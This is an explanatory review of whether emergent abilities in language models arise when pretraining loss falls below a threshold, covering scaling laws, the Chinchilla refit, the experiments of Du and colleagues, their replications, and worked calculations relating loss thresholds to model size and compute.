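# Pretraining loss thresholds as an explanation of emergent abilities in language models

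## Emergent abilities, pretraining loss and scaling laws

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. This training, called pretraining, lowers the model's average prediction error. The error falls further, by a fairly predictable amount, when developers use a larger model, more text or more computing power. Scores on some tests, such as exam questions or arithmetic problems, improve less steadily. Small models do no better than guessing, and models several times larger often do no better either, but past some size the scores climb. Researchers call such abilities emergent, and the smooth curve for prediction error does not show when they will appear. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that scaling laws, the formulas that relate error to size and data, predict how much a model improves with more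 computing power but not which skills it acquires in which order.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposes that emergent abilities appear when a model's pretraining loss, or average prediction error, falls below a threshold. Models trained on the same data to the same loss would then perform equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they had processed.

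### Tokens, compute and loss

Language models process text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often whole words or parts of words. Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts. GPT-3, the OpenAI model described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 175 billion parameters. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) therefore approximates the compute for a model with N parameters and D training tokens as 6ND. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, so a single run can supply many models at successively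 lower losses.

At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The cross-entropy loss at that position, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Pretraining loss is the average of these values over the training distribution. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.0067 to the correct tokens in a four-token passage, the losses are 0.11, 0.69, 3.00 and 5.01 nats. Their average is 2.2 nats, most of which comes from the two badly predicted tokens.

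Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it expresses the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 2.2 nats is a perplexity of about 9, meaning the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. At a loss of 2.0, the perplexity is about 7.4, so differences that look negligible in nats can matter.

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions to make. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers often use bits per byte, which is the total loss on a text, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes.

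### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on as many as 23 billion tokens and found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as neither of the other two is the bottleneck. Doubling the number of parameters, for example, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula for size and data together:

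L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Their published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Even perfect knowledge of the language would leave some uncertainty about the next word, and scaling cannot remove it. A/N^α is the loss added by using a finite network, because a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with N parameters predicts less well than the ideal predictor even after perfect training. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps.

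Two DeepMind models show how the terms trade off. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99 nats for Gopher and 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's smaller size adds about 0.03 nats, while its extra training data removes about 0.09. The loss therefore depends on how a developer divides compute between model size and data, not only on the total.

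Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published plot and found that the formula fits them poorly with these coefficients. This was partly due to rounding. The fitted β was 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The fitting procedure had also stopped before it converged, which one of the original researchers confirmed. The refitted values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the ranking is unchanged but the gap is half as large. The advice to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion has held up better than the coefficients. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested it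 against a range of perturbations and found it robust.

Either version of the formula describes loss for one dataset and one tokenizer, so a loss of 2.0 in the DeepMind experiments is not equivalent to a loss of 2.0 elsewhere. The formula's shape carries over to other settings, and in particular, many different pairs of N and D still lead to the same loss. Researchers need such pairs to separate the effect of loss from the effect of size.

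### Emergence as a matter of size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They reasoned that extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore not have predicted it. One of their examples is adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and 2 × 10^22 FLOPs. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOPs.

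The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that this definition is the most used in the academic literature. But some researchers from complexity science speak of emergence only when there is evidence of a new, simpler mechanism inside the network, which a jump on a benchmark does not provide. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that many people also took the 2022 definition as evidence that abilities cannot be forecast.

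Model size seemed a reasonable measure in 2022 because developers then trained models of different sizes on the same amount of text. All eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, were trained on 300 billion tokens. When the number of tokens D is constant, loss in the scaling law depends only on the number of parameters N, so a plot against parameters differs from a plot against loss only in the scale of its horizontal axis. Once developers began to vary the amount of text, size alone no longer determined loss.

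The best-known case is LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the version with 13 billion parameters scored 46.9% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against 43.9% for GPT-3 with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues had listed 175 billion parameters as the size at which the GPT-3 family acquired this ability. LLaMA-13B was trained on one trillion tokens, so its training compute by the 6ND rule was 7.8 × 10^22 FLOPs, about a quarter of GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23. The gap in scores was larger between smaller models. LLaMA scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters, while PaLM, a Google model, scored 25.4% with 8 billion, about what guessing would give on a four-option test.

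From the models' parameter and token counts, the published formula predicts a loss of 2.00 nats for GPT-3 and 2.02 for LLaMA-13B; the refitted coefficients give 2.01 and 2.05. On those counts alone, GPT-3 should have been slightly ahead. Du and colleagues attribute LLaMA's advantage to better filtering of the training data as well as to more tokens, which seems right. The comparison is strong evidence against parameter count or compute as a measure of ability, but only weak evidence for loss, because the two models were trained on different text.

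Chinchilla and Gopher are a somewhat cleaner comparison because one company trained both on nearly the same mixture of sources. Chinchilla had lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. However, two models are too few to establish the curve relating MMLU score to loss.

### Earlier uses of loss as an index

The idea of judging a model by its loss is older than the threshold proposal. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and measured their loss on books, Wikipedia and other text. They found that loss on the unfamiliar text depended almost entirely on validation loss, meaning loss on held-out text of the kind used in training. It did not depend on how long a model had trained or how close it was to convergence. They called this transfer, but they measured only how well the models predicted text,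 not their test scores. Brown and colleagues linked loss to task performance in passing, writing that log loss "correlates well with many downstream tasks".

Wei and colleagues plotted MMLU scores against perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for the Gopher and Chinchilla models. The plot had much the same shape as their plot against compute. They attributed the similarity to the close correlation between perplexity and compute across these models. They also warned that differences in training data complicate comparisons of perplexity between model families, and concluded that emergence probably depends on many correlated variables. The plot shows that loss could serve as the horizontal axis, but not that it is a better choice than scale.

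Separating the effect of model size from that of loss requires comparing models of different sizes at the same loss. Training checkpoints make this possible, because a large model early in training can have the same perplexity as a small one near the end. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) made this comparison with OPT, a family of models from Meta that share their training data and tokenizer. They evaluated checkpoints of six model sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests. Each prompt included a few solved examples. Validation perplexity predicted the scores well regardless of model size, and models with matching perplexity also made similar predictions for individual tokens. This is the closest earlier work to that of Du and colleagues.

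Two early exceptions appeared during the training of the LLaMA models, where scores on most benchmarks improved as training perplexity fell. Results on SIQA, a test of social common sense, were so noisy that Touvron and colleagues doubted the test's reliability. On WinoGrande, which requires working out what a pronoun refers to, the models with 33 and 65 billion parameters performed similarly during training despite their different perplexities.

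*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the pattern to different ways of stretching a limited supply of data. Runs from every strategy and scale fall on a single curve when plotted against validation loss in bits per byte. However, accuracy on some of the tests was near random for small and medium models, so the researchers replaced it with the loss on the correct answer. Because that loss keeps improving where accuracy is flat, the substitution hides the plateau that an explanation of emergence must account for.

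Explaining emergent abilities by pretraining loss involves two claims. The single-curve claim is that models trained on the same data to the same loss perform equally, whatever their size or token count. The threshold claim is that on some tasks performance stays at chance level until the loss falls to a certain value. Xia and colleagues supply evidence for the first claim, but the second doesn't follow from it, since performance could improve from the start. Du and colleagues argue for both claims and accordingly redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. Critics had already objected that the flat stretch at chance level comes from how tests are scored.

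### The tests

Five tests recur in this debate. They differ in the score expected from random guessing, which matters when a claim depends on scores that stay at chance level.

- **MMLU** (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. Guessing scores 25%.
- **C-Eval** is a Chinese counterpart, with four-option exam questions that range from the humanities to engineering. Guessing again scores 25%.
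- **GSM8K** contains school-level mathematics word problems. The model has to produce the final number itself, usually after writing out its reasoning, so guessing scores close to zero.
- **TriviaQA** asks for short factual answers. In the "closed-book" form used here the model has no documents to consult, and guessing scores close to zero.
- **HellaSwag** gives the start of a story or a set of instructions and four possible continuations. Its makers selected wrong endings that fool language models but not people, who choose correctly 95.6% of the time. Guessing scores 25%.

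## The experiments behind the loss-threshold proposal

Testing the threshold claim takes more compute than testing the single-curve claim, because some of the models must reach losses low enough to score above chance on hard tests. Du and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, trained one set of models that could be used to test both claims and a second set, requiring less compute, that ended up being used mainly to test the single-curve claim.

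### Two sets of models

The first set consists of three long runs. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and a model with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, or around 70 for each of the smaller models and almost 60 for the largest. By the 6ND rule, the runs used about 2.7 × 10^22, 1.1 × 10^23 and 4.8 × 10^23 FLOPs, so the largest took roughly 1.5 times the compute of GPT-3.

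All three models were trained on the same corpus, which contained four English tokens for every Chinese one. The English part was 80% web pages and 10% code, with the rest from books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and Stack Exchange. The models also used the same tokenizer, which had a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, and the same architecture, which closely resembled LLaMA's. A difference in loss between two checkpoints therefore reflects how well they predict the same kind of text, tokenized in the same way.

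The second set consists of 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. Unlike checkpoints from the middle of the long runs, each of these models completed its own learning rate schedule. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers reduce it over the course of a run, and a model performs best for its token count if the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends.

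The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts the same loss, 2.24, for two of the 28 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens and one with 6 billion parameters trained on 67 billion. On Du and colleagues' corpus the losses would not be exactly 2.24, but they should be close to each other. If only loss matters, the two models should get the same scores, even though the smaller one is trained on more than seven times as many tokens and uses nearly twice the compute.

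Du and colleagues scored the models on 12 tests covering six kinds of task in both English and Chinese: factual questions without access to documents, choosing the likely continuation of a passage, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams, and mathematics word problems. The models answered from a prompt alone, without fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task). For most of the tests, the prompt included a few solved examples. In the mathematics prompts, these examples also showed the working (chain-of-thought prompting).

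### One curve for all sizes

Equal pretraining loss does not obviously imply equal scores. A model gives the correct answer to a question with probability *e*^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its task loss on that answer. Pretraining loss is an average over the whole corpus, and Du and colleagues observed that losses vary from document to document, so two models could reach the same average while being good at different things. Task loss also depends on how well a model handles material unlike its training text, and a larger model might do this better even at equal pretraining loss. In computer vision, very large networks often do better on new images than smaller ones that fit the training images just as well.

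In these experiments, models of different sizes showed no visible difference in test performance at the same loss. On each test, the checkpoints of all three long runs fell on a single curve when their scores were plotted against loss. Near a loss of 2.0, for example, two of the models had indistinguishable TriviaQA scores.

The table gives the correlation between loss and score across the three runs. The Pearson coefficient measures how close the points are to a straight line. The Spearman coefficient measures how consistently scores rise as loss falls, even if the points follow a curve. For both, −1 indicates a perfect relationship and 0 indicates none.

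| Test | Task | Questions | Spearman | Pearson | Scores improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 11,313 | −0.996 | −0.994 | From the start |
| NLPCC-KBQA (Chinese) | Factual questions | 10,613 | −0.984 | −0.982 | From the start |
| HellaSwag | Likely continuation | 10,042 | −0.996 | −0.994 | From the start |
| ClozeT (Chinese) | Likely continuation | 938 | −0.986 | −0.985 | From the start |
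| RACE | Reading comprehension | 4,934 | −0.977 | −0.963 | From the start |
| C3 (Chinese) | Reading comprehension | 3,816 | −0.988 | −0.993 | From the start |
| WinoGrande | Pronouns | 1,267 | −0.978 | −0.988 | From the start |
| CLUEWSC (Chinese) | Pronouns | 508 | −0.947 | −0.972 | From the start |
| MMLU | Exams | 14,042 | −0.804 | −0.903 | Below about 2.2 |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | Exams | 1,346 | −0.831 | −0.884 | Below about 2.2 |
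| GSM8K | Mathematics | 1,319 | −0.975 | −0.874 | Below about 2.2 |
| GSM8K-Chinese | Mathematics | 1,212 | −0.948 | −0.829 | Below about 2.2 |

The strong correlation coefficients for the first eight tests are weaker evidence for the single-curve claim than they look. In any one run, loss falls and scores rise as training goes on, so pooling three runs would give a strong correlation even if one model were consistently a point or two behind the others at the same loss. A more direct test would measure the difference in scores between model sizes at the same loss, but Du and colleagues relied on inspecting the plots. The runs also cover only partly overlapping ranges of loss. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can't reach the lowest losses however long it trains, so the low-loss end of each curve presumably comes from the 32-billion-parameter model alone.

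The comparison with compute is more persuasive. At 10^22 FLOPs, the smallest of the three models has processed about 1.1 trillion tokens and the largest only about 52 billion. When Du and colleagues plotted the same scores against compute instead of loss, the three models followed separate curves on most tests. Only the horizontal axis had changed, so the points on the loss plot line up because of something about loss, and not merely because all models improve with training.

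The final scores of the 28 smaller models also largely fell on shared curves, and their intermediate checkpoints followed the same trend with more scatter. Loss on the mixed corpus predicted scores in both languages, which Du and colleagues take to mean that the models learn English and Chinese in similar ways. The constant ratio of English to Chinese may also help explain this, since the average loss would probably predict Chinese scores less well if some models had seen much less Chinese than others.

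### LLaMA and Pythia

Du and colleagues then examined models trained by other developers. For LLaMA, they read loss and scores off the published training plots for four model sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and six tests of factual knowledge and common sense. On each test, most of the points followed a single trend across model sizes. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter model, which scored worse than smaller models with the same loss when that loss was above 1.8. Its loss was in this range only during the first 10% of its training tokens.

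Du and colleagues suggest that the LLaMA team may have applied exponential smoothing to the plots, which replaces each value with a weighted average of it and earlier values. When scores are rising fast, a smoothed score lags behind the true one, so the model looks worse than it was. This could explain the exception, but only if smoothing affected the scores more than the loss. A smoothed loss also lags and stays too high, which makes the model look better than it was at a given loss. Du and colleagues couldn't confirm the explanation without the checkpoints. The LLaMA team had also reported a loose connection between scores and perplexity on two of the six tests, SIQA and WinoGrande.

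Du and colleagues ran a cleaner check on Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. They measured the loss of four model sizes, from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile and compared it with existing scores on six tests, including school science questions and predicting the last word of a passage. On every test, the results for all four sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss.

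### The threshold near 2.2

On MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and GSM8K-Chinese, all three long-run models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. MMLU accuracy, for instance, stayed around 25% until then. Below 2.2, scores on all four tests rose gradually. On the other eight tests, scores improved from the earliest checkpoints.

The agreement between model sizes is essential because loss, tokens and compute all change together within a single run. One run therefore can't show whether a model rises above chance at a certain loss or after a certain number of tokens. A larger model reaches a loss of 2.2 after fewer tokens than a smaller one, so if the number of tokens were the deciding factor, the three models would have risen above chance at different losses.

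Du and colleagues found it surprising that the threshold was about the same for four tests that differ in language, subject, prompting and form of answer. But these are essentially two kinds of test. MMLU and C-Eval are both four-option exams, and GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems.

The correlations in the table are also weak evidence that the tests share only an approximate threshold. Suppose that a share *p* of the checkpoints lies on a truly flat stretch, where scores are in random order, and that the remaining checkpoints are in perfect order. The Spearman coefficient would then be about −(1 − *p*³). This gives a flat share of 58% for MMLU, 55% for C-Eval, 29% for GSM8K and 37% for the Chinese version of GSM8K. If scores on all four tests rose above chance at exactly the same loss, the shares should be similar, because the checkpoints are the same.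 Either the MMLU and C-Eval scores are noisier, or the mathematics scores start to rise at a somewhat higher loss. This rough calculation can't distinguish between the two.

Du and colleagues also scored the three models on three BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: arithmetic, unscrambling words, and transliterating words into the International Phonetic Alphabet. They left out a fourth, detecting figures of speech, because its test set was too small to give stable scores. The curve for each of the three tasks had a visible tipping point, which supports the existence of thresholds. Du and colleagues don't give the losses at which the tipping points occurred, so the results don't show that the tasks share a threshold.

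Du and colleagues hypothesize that harder tests have a threshold and easier ones don't. RACE and MMLU both use multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, yet only MMLU has a flat stretch. RACE supplies an article that contains what the model needs, while MMLU and C-Eval require knowledge at high-school, college or professional level. For GSM8K, Du and colleagues point out that researchers considered such problems out of reach for pretrained models before chain-of-thought prompting. The hypothesis is plausible, but nobody measured difficulty independently of the curves that it is meant to explain. TriviaQA fits the hypothesis poorly, since it also requires broad knowledge and offers no answer options, yet scores on it rise from the start.

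### How much three runs can show

The 28 smaller models add little to the test of the threshold claim. All of them stayed close to chance on the four threshold tests, as the claim predicts, but that result would also fit the older view that such tests require a large model or a great deal of compute. None of these models used more than 9 × 10^21 FLOPs, a third of the compute of the smallest long run, and their plotted losses go down only to about 2.2. A sharper test would have needed some of them to reach losses well below 2.2.

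Du and colleagues acknowledge that LLaMA and Pythia can't supply the missing evidence. The LLaMA team published no MMLU or GSM8K scores from during training, and even the largest Pythia model doesn't beat chance on either test. Pythia performs this poorly despite losses of 1.6 to 1.9 on the Pile, well below 2.2, which shows that the 2.2 threshold is specific to one corpus and tokenizer.

That leaves three runs on one corpus, one per model size. Du and colleagues report no error bars because repeating the training was too expensive. Training the 32-billion-parameter model alone took 20 days on 2,048 GPUs. The runs contain nearly 200 checkpoints, but checkpoints from the same run are not independent evidence, since anything unusual about a run affects all its later checkpoints. It's unclear how far the threshold would move if the same model were trained again.

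The value of 2.2 is also imprecise. Du and colleagues read it from the curves and give no uncertainty interval. On C-Eval, which has 1,346 questions, guessing produces a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. A model has to score about two points above 25% before its improvement can be distinguished from guessing, so the visible threshold probably comes at a slightly lower loss than the real start of the improvement. On MMLU, which has ten times as many questions, the standard error is 0.4 points, so this bias is smaller.

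Other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly, because the corpus contains proprietary text. Du and colleagues promised to release checkpoints of the 28 smaller models, which others could use to examine the single-curve claim. But none of those models scored clearly above chance on the four tests where the threshold appears.

### Tests on other models

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports the most direct replication. Snell, Wallace and colleagues tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of the public RedPajama corpus. The benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (common-sense knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable). On each one, scores stayed flat until the loss fell to a level that was consistent across model sizes, then rose.

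To locate the turn, Snell and colleagues fitted a line with one bend:

score = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

Here L is the pretraining loss, B is the score on the flat stretch, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss threshold. The fitted thresholds were 1.984 nats for GSM8K, 1.833 for CoLA, 1.827 for CommonsenseQA and 1.814 for MMLU.

This is good evidence that thresholds are not peculiar to one private corpus, but rather poor evidence that they share a value. Three of the four thresholds are within 0.02 nats of each other, but GSM8K rises above chance at a loss 0.17 nats higher than MMLU does (a perplexity of 7.3 against 6.1). Du and colleagues' correlations also hinted that mathematics scores start to rise first. However, the early rise on GSM8K may not reflect much mathematical ability. Three checkpoints of the smallest model were already past the fitted threshold but scored under 3%,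 and always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%.

The replication has two weaknesses. First, fitting a line with one bend produces a threshold even when the true relationship is a smooth curve, so the fit can't establish that a threshold exists, only where it would be. Snell and colleagues note that earlier work had described test performance well with an exponential function of loss, and say they chose the bent line because it marks a definite starting point. Second, the smallest model scored barely above chance on every test, so the claim that models of different sizes start improving at the same loss depends mostly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which differ in size by less than a factor of two. The two studies complement each other, since the model sizes in Du and colleagues' long runs differ by a factor of 21, while the replication uses public models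 and fits its thresholds explicitly.

Snell and colleagues also found that removing the five solved examples from the MMLU prompt had no meaningful effect on the threshold, but that fine-tuning on a task made scores begin to rise at higher losses. The shift was the same for all model sizes at a given loss, which further supports the single-curve claim. The shift also means that a threshold describes when a pretrained model shows an ability in response to a prompt, and that a little extra training can bring the ability out earlier.

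Their choice of tests makes the difficulty hypothesis less convincing. CoLA covers grammar and CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge. Neither is a professional exam, yet performance on both rose above chance at almost the same loss as on MMLU. Du and colleagues, by contrast, found steady improvement on their common-sense tests. Difficulty as a person would judge it probably doesn't explain the difference between the two groups of tests.

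*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tested the idea on a smaller scale, using small transformers of several sizes trained on an artificial recall task rather than natural language. Larger models acquired the relevant abilities after fewer training examples, but all sizes did so at nearly the same loss on held-out data. One ability appeared at a loss of about 0.065 and another at slightly more than 0.1. In one comparison, though, the smallest model acquired the ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others. These losses can't be compared with those of models trained on text, but the result shows that models can acquire different abilities at different losses while each ability has roughly the same threshold at every size.

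The single-curve claim has much wider support. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), which is generally sceptical about predicting test scores, cites three separate groups who found that models with equal pretraining loss tend to perform equally, regardless of size or number of training tokens. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) extends the pattern to different architectures trained on the same data, although it measures loss on the tests rather than accuracy. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview, puts the claim strongly, stating that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if the pretraining data is fixed. These findings don't show whether the shared curve has a flat stretch.

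### The new definition and its limits

Du and colleagues use both findings to define an emergent ability as one that appears only at lower loss. They add that performance should improve steadily once the loss is below the threshold. The definition covers the cases that Wei and colleagues described in terms of size, because larger models trained on the same number of tokens have lower loss. The 2022 warning about extrapolation still applies, but now to models whose loss is above the threshold.

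Taken literally, the definition covers more abilities than Du and colleagues intend. An untrained network that spreads its predictions evenly over a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens has a loss of about 11 nats and performs at chance on every test. Every ability a model acquires is therefore absent at some higher loss, and so fits the definition. Du and colleagues say that TriviaQA and HellaSwag scores improve from the start, but their first checkpoint came after about 43 billion tokens, when the loss was already below 3. These tests may well have thresholds too, at higher losses that the models passed before that checkpoint. If so, the division between these tests and those with observed thresholds partly reflects when the measurements began, and "emergent" means something closer to "appearing late in training".

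Du and colleagues are fairly open about what they did not test. All their models are standard transformers trained with the same optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and non-transformer architectures might behave differently. Their NeurIPS abstract therefore restricts the single-curve claim to transformers with a fixed corpus, tokenizer and architecture. Elsewhere they are less careful, and conclude from the LLaMA and Pythia results that the relationship does not depend on language or training framework.

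Losses from different corpora or tokenizers are not directly comparable, so Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model on the same public text and adjusting for vocabulary size. Even with this method, MMLU would not have a universal threshold. Snell and colleagues used the same web text to measure the loss of two OpenLLaMA series trained on different corpora. One series began to score above chance on MMLU at a loss of 2.23, and the other at 2.32.

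Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests after pretraining, can raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K, so developers can sometimes improve performance without lowering pretraining loss. Du and colleagues also warn that there may be no further tipping points at lower losses. They worry that companies could take their results as a reason to build ever larger models in pursuit of new abilities, and waste the compute.

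## What happens to a jump when loss replaces model size on the axis

Wei and colleagues located their jumps by model size and compute, while Du and colleagues located theirs by loss. The scaling law implies that if an ability appears at a fixed loss, models trained on the same amount of text will seem to acquire it at a fixed size, and that size will change when the amount of text changes.

### From a loss threshold to a size threshold

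Du and colleagues write performance on an emergent ability as a function of pretraining loss L:

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here η is the loss threshold and f is a function that increases as loss falls. Performance is normalized so that random guessing scores 0. On a four-option test, for example, a raw score of 40% becomes (40 − 25) / 75 = 0.2.

To bring in model size, they borrow a formula from Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, who found that loss follows a power law plus a constant in models of images, video, captioned images and mathematical problems. For a fixed number of training tokens, the loss of a model with N parameters is

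L(N) = L∞ + (N0/N)^α

L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on that many tokens, and N0 and α are fitted constants. A model scores above chance when L(N) is below η, so the critical size comes from solving that inequality for N:

1. Start from L∞ + (N0/N)^α < η and subtract L∞, which gives (N0/N)^α < η − L∞.
2. Raise both sides to the power 1/α, which gives N0/N < (η − L∞)^(1/α).
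3. Rearrange to get N > N0 · (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Models below this size score 0, and models above it score f(L(N)), which grows with N. Wei and colleagues described this pattern. The derivation only works if η is greater than L∞. Otherwise the models have too little training text, and no size is large enough to bring the loss down to η.

The critical size for a task varies with the number of training tokens, because L∞ does. In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, L∞ is E + B/D^β, and N0 is A^(1/α), or about 47 million parameters. Suppose the loss threshold η is 2.2 and every model in a family is trained on 300 billion tokens, as the GPT-3 models were. Then L∞ is 1.69 + 0.25 = 1.94, which leaves 0.26 nats for the size term. Raising 0.26 to the power −1/0.34 gives about 53, so the critical size is 53 × 47 million, or 2.5 billion parameters. With 100 billion tokens the critical size is 8.9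 billion, and with a trillion it is 1.2 billion. Two developers could therefore report size thresholds that differ by a factor of seven for an ability with a single loss threshold.

These numbers are only an illustration, since the threshold comes from one corpus and the coefficients from another. The mismatch matters a lot for the GPT-3 family, which needed 175 billion parameters for MMLU in the list by Wei and colleagues, not 2.5 billion. The formula predicts a loss of 2.09 for the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters and 2.00 for the one with 175 billion, so on this scale the family's threshold would lie between those values.

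### Where three models would cross the threshold

The same calculation gives the number of tokens a single model needs to reach a loss of 2.2. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size term A/N^α is 0.308. Subtracting that and E from 2.2 leaves 0.202 nats for the data term B/D^β, which falls to that value after about 660 billion tokens. The table gives the results for the three model sizes in Du and colleagues' long runs.

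| Parameters | Tokens to reach 2.2 | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 660 billion | 440 | 5.9 × 10^21 |
| 6 billion | 130 billion | 22 | 4.7 × 10^21 |
| 32 billion | 56 billion | 1.8 | 1.1 × 10^22 |

The largest model has 21 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the token counts differ by a factor of 12, but the compute differs by a factor of only 2.3. According to the formula, the least compute that can reach a loss of 2.2 is 4.3 × 10^21 FLOPs, with a model of 3.5 billion parameters trained on about 200 billion tokens. The three model sizes lie on either side of this optimum, and the compute required changes slowly near an optimum. So for models with a reasonable balance between parameters and tokens, a loss threshold looks much like a compute threshold.

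A model with 500 million parameters would need about 44 trillion tokens and 30 times the minimum compute to reach a loss of 2.2. Below about 340 million parameters, no amount of data is enough, because the model's lowest possible loss, E + A/N^α, is above 2.2. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* calls this lowest loss the model-bound floor. The data term sets a similar limit, since no model of any size could reach 2.2 on fewer than about 24 billion tokens.

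These figures depend on the fitted coefficients. The refitted coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues move the crossings to 1.5 trillion, 110 billion and 40 billion tokens, and raise the minimum size to 820 million parameters. The smallest model's crossing changes most, because that model must train far beyond the usual number of tokens per parameter. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that formulas fitted at typical ratios overestimate the benefit of extra data at extreme ones, so the original estimate of 660 billion tokens for the smallest model is probably too low.

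One of Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models had 6 billion parameters and was trained on 250 billion tokens, nearly twice the 130 billion in the table. Both sets of coefficients give it a predicted loss of 2.15, yet none of the 28 clearly beat chance on the four threshold tests, so the crossings on their corpus probably came later than in the example.

Coefficients for a different corpus move the numbers in the opposite direction. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* fitted the formula to models with up to 600 million parameters trained on Dolma-3, a public collection of text. With those values, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reaches 2.2 after only 64 billion tokens, though a loss of 2.2 on that corpus would not represent the same level of ability. With every set of coefficients, larger models cross the threshold after fewer tokens, and the compute at the crossing varies by a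 factor of two to five while model size varies by a factor of 21.

### What a change of axis can and cannot do

The three models in the example have separate curves when scores are plotted against tokens, and these start to rise above chance at 56, 130 and 660 billion tokens. Plotted against loss, all three curves start to rise at a loss of 2.2, and they coincide everywhere else too if scores depend on loss alone. This overlap is a finding about the models, because changing the axis would not by itself produce it. Within a single run, however, loss falls steadily as tokens accumulate, apart from noise, so replacing tokens with loss only relabels the axis.

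Relabelling an axis cannot remove a kink, a point where a curve's slope changes suddenly. The score's slope along a new axis equals its slope along the loss axis multiplied by the rate at which loss changes along the new axis. Just above the loss threshold, the score's slope is zero, and it stays zero on the new axis if that rate is finite. Just below the threshold, the slope is not zero, and it stays nonzero as long as loss is still changing. In the scaling law, loss changes with the logarithm of model size at the rate −α(N0/N)^α, which is neither zero nor infinite at the critical size. A kink on the loss axis is therefore also a kink on an axis of parameters, tokens or compute, and vice versa. Flat stretches and true jumps, where the score leaps from one value to another, also remain.

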